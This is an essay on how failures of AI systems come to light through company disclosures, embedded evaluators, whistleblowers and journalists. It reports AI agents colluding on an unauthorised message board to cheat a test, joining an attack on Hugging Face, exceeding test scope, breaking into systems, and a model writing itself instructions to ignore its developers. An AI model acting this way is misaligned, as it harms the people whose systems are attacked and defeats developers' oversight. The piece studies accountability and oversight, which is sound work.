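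The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and could talk to staff. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI also published a report, but the METR researchers had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

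OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI had said elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into either of these, or assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

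The investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access too. Because they had so little time, the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the attack. They noticed the AI readers sometimes understated the agents' deception.

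OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation, in line with METR's usual policy, but it gave METR free AI use worth around $400,000 at normal prices. It also invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data, which a company determined to hide the facts would not have done. But their access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a company is less likely to cooperate the more it has to hide.

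### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An evaluator already inside a company might notice a failure before it becomes an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

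The evaluators' terms differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out METR's access, while OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) introduces the four groups working at OpenAI. Three of them study how models behave, and the fourth, Goodfire, examines the calculations inside the models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) add details about each group's own terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four agreements.

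| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, plus company laptops and office space | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Test results, monitoring records and saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
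| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and employees' statements need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

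(In a reinforcement learning run, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success.)

Anthropic's redaction categories include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo Research and Transluce can also explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. This right is useful because a reader who knows that something important is missing can ask OpenAI about it.

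The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models is more serious. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal model, so Transluce could not publish a similar discovery under its current terms. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act on them.

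Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups.

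OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, because evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. This risk could justify keeping OpenAI's most valuable secrets on its own computers, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator using one of those computers shouldn't read messages about a safety problem.

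### How independent are the evaluators?

Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR has its own funding and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Goodfire is harder to call independent. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

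An evaluator can also depend on a company in ways that don't involve money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

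Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges is right that this makes the arrangement sound better than it is, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. But Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's reports. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report, it would have to explain why, and many people would assume the worst.

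The evaluators have already helped to uncover a failure that Anthropic had overlooked. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR did not discover the break-in, but Anthropic might not have found it if it had not been preparing material for an outsider.

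Some testers can publish without waiting for a developer because they run their own experiments and keep the records. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in August, when it reported on its test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. Irregular also had records but, as the developers' contractor, was less forthcoming.

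### What the public version left out

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much public readers can miss. Anthropic wrote in the report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It published one version of the report and gave METR a fuller, internal one.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

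So a careful reader of only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk and still been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring. The review corrects that impression without revealing the examples. METR's independence matters so much because readers have to rely on its judgment of how bad those examples were.

Anthropic could have blocked or redacted this review, because the review began before the October agreement. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, so they could learn only about problems that Anthropic had found and written down.

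A later METR team had much more data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company has an interest in deciding that it hasn't passed such a threshold, so a second opinion is valuable even when there is no accident to investigate.

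### Employees who speak up

Employees can notice things that an evaluator doesn't know to ask about, and they don't need the company to invite them in. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

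An engineer on another team who finds the same danger has less protection. California's general labour law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but a near miss may not break any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors, such as Irregular's staff, or an employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

The EU's rules cover more people. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees as well as current ones. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the person must reasonably believe a breach has occurred, and it is uncertain how much the Act requires of developers during research.

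American federal law mainly protects AI workers who report wrongdoing that is not specific to AI, such as securities fraud. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap, the largest in the existing rules. It would cover people who report serious dangers from AI, even when the developer has broken no law.

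The evidence that money brings employees forward is stronger than the evidence that legal protection does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 percent elsewhere. Employees did not reveal a larger share after a 2002 law strengthened their job protection, though the sample covers only two years after the law. Most of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

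The AI laws offer whistleblowers protection but no comparable reward. The health care model would be hard to copy, because the government recovers no money from a near miss. A legislature could pay whistleblowers from fines for failing to report, but California's fines are so small that a share might not make up for losing a career, let alone stock in an AI company.

OpenAI once used employees' stock to keep them quiet after they left. Until 2024 it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

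In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, raising a newer question about whether staff can speak freely to evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Forlini, Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke its rules for handling information, and it has not linked the firings to METR. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may now say less to evaluators.

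OpenAI's rules also make a tip less useful to an evaluator. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears retaliation can therefore expect the company to find out soon. The evaluators can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, which prevents them from publishing gossip as fact. Apollo Research can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

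### Victims, researchers and journalists

Once a failure reaches the outside world, people can discover it without the company's cooperation, as Hugging Face and the researchers who found the hijacked German wiki did. Neither had an agreement with OpenAI that let it redact or delay their findings.

But victims often don't notice an intrusion, as in the Medicare breach. A victim who does find an intruder may not be able to tell whether it was an AI model or a person, or which company's model it was. A victim may also prefer to stay silent, since announcing the breach would show customers that its systems were easy to enter.

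Journalists can connect cases that victims see as separate. A company that has kept quiet may also answer a newspaper's questions, as Google did about Gemini's break-ins. Journalists can also reveal failures known only inside a company, such as SpaceShipTwo's damaged tail, though they usually need an insider's help.

Reporters also need a story that readers will care about. A model that hacks a health system will make the news, but one that invents company earnings in a test probably won't, even if the invented earnings reveal more about a fault in its training.

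### Failures that everyone could miss

In one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. This kind of failure would have been the hardest to find if OpenAI had decided to say nothing.

An agency like the NTSB would have had no accident to investigate, and there was no victim to complain. METR might have found the instructions, but only if they came from the training run it had agreed to study. Transluce might have found them but been unable to publish its findings, because the model was internal. An employee could have gone to the California attorney general, but SB 53 would protect them only if they worked on serious risks and reasonably believed that the incident broke the law or posed a substantial danger of catastrophe. A journalist could have learned of it from a leak, but an employee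 would have had to risk their job to leak the 27 strange notes.

A failure is least likely to be discovered when the company itself hasn't noticed it. Employees can't report what nobody has seen, and evaluators usually start with the records the company provides. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the evidence was in its own files. If a developer deletes such files, or never records what its models do during training, an honest employee or independent evaluator who searches later will find nothing.
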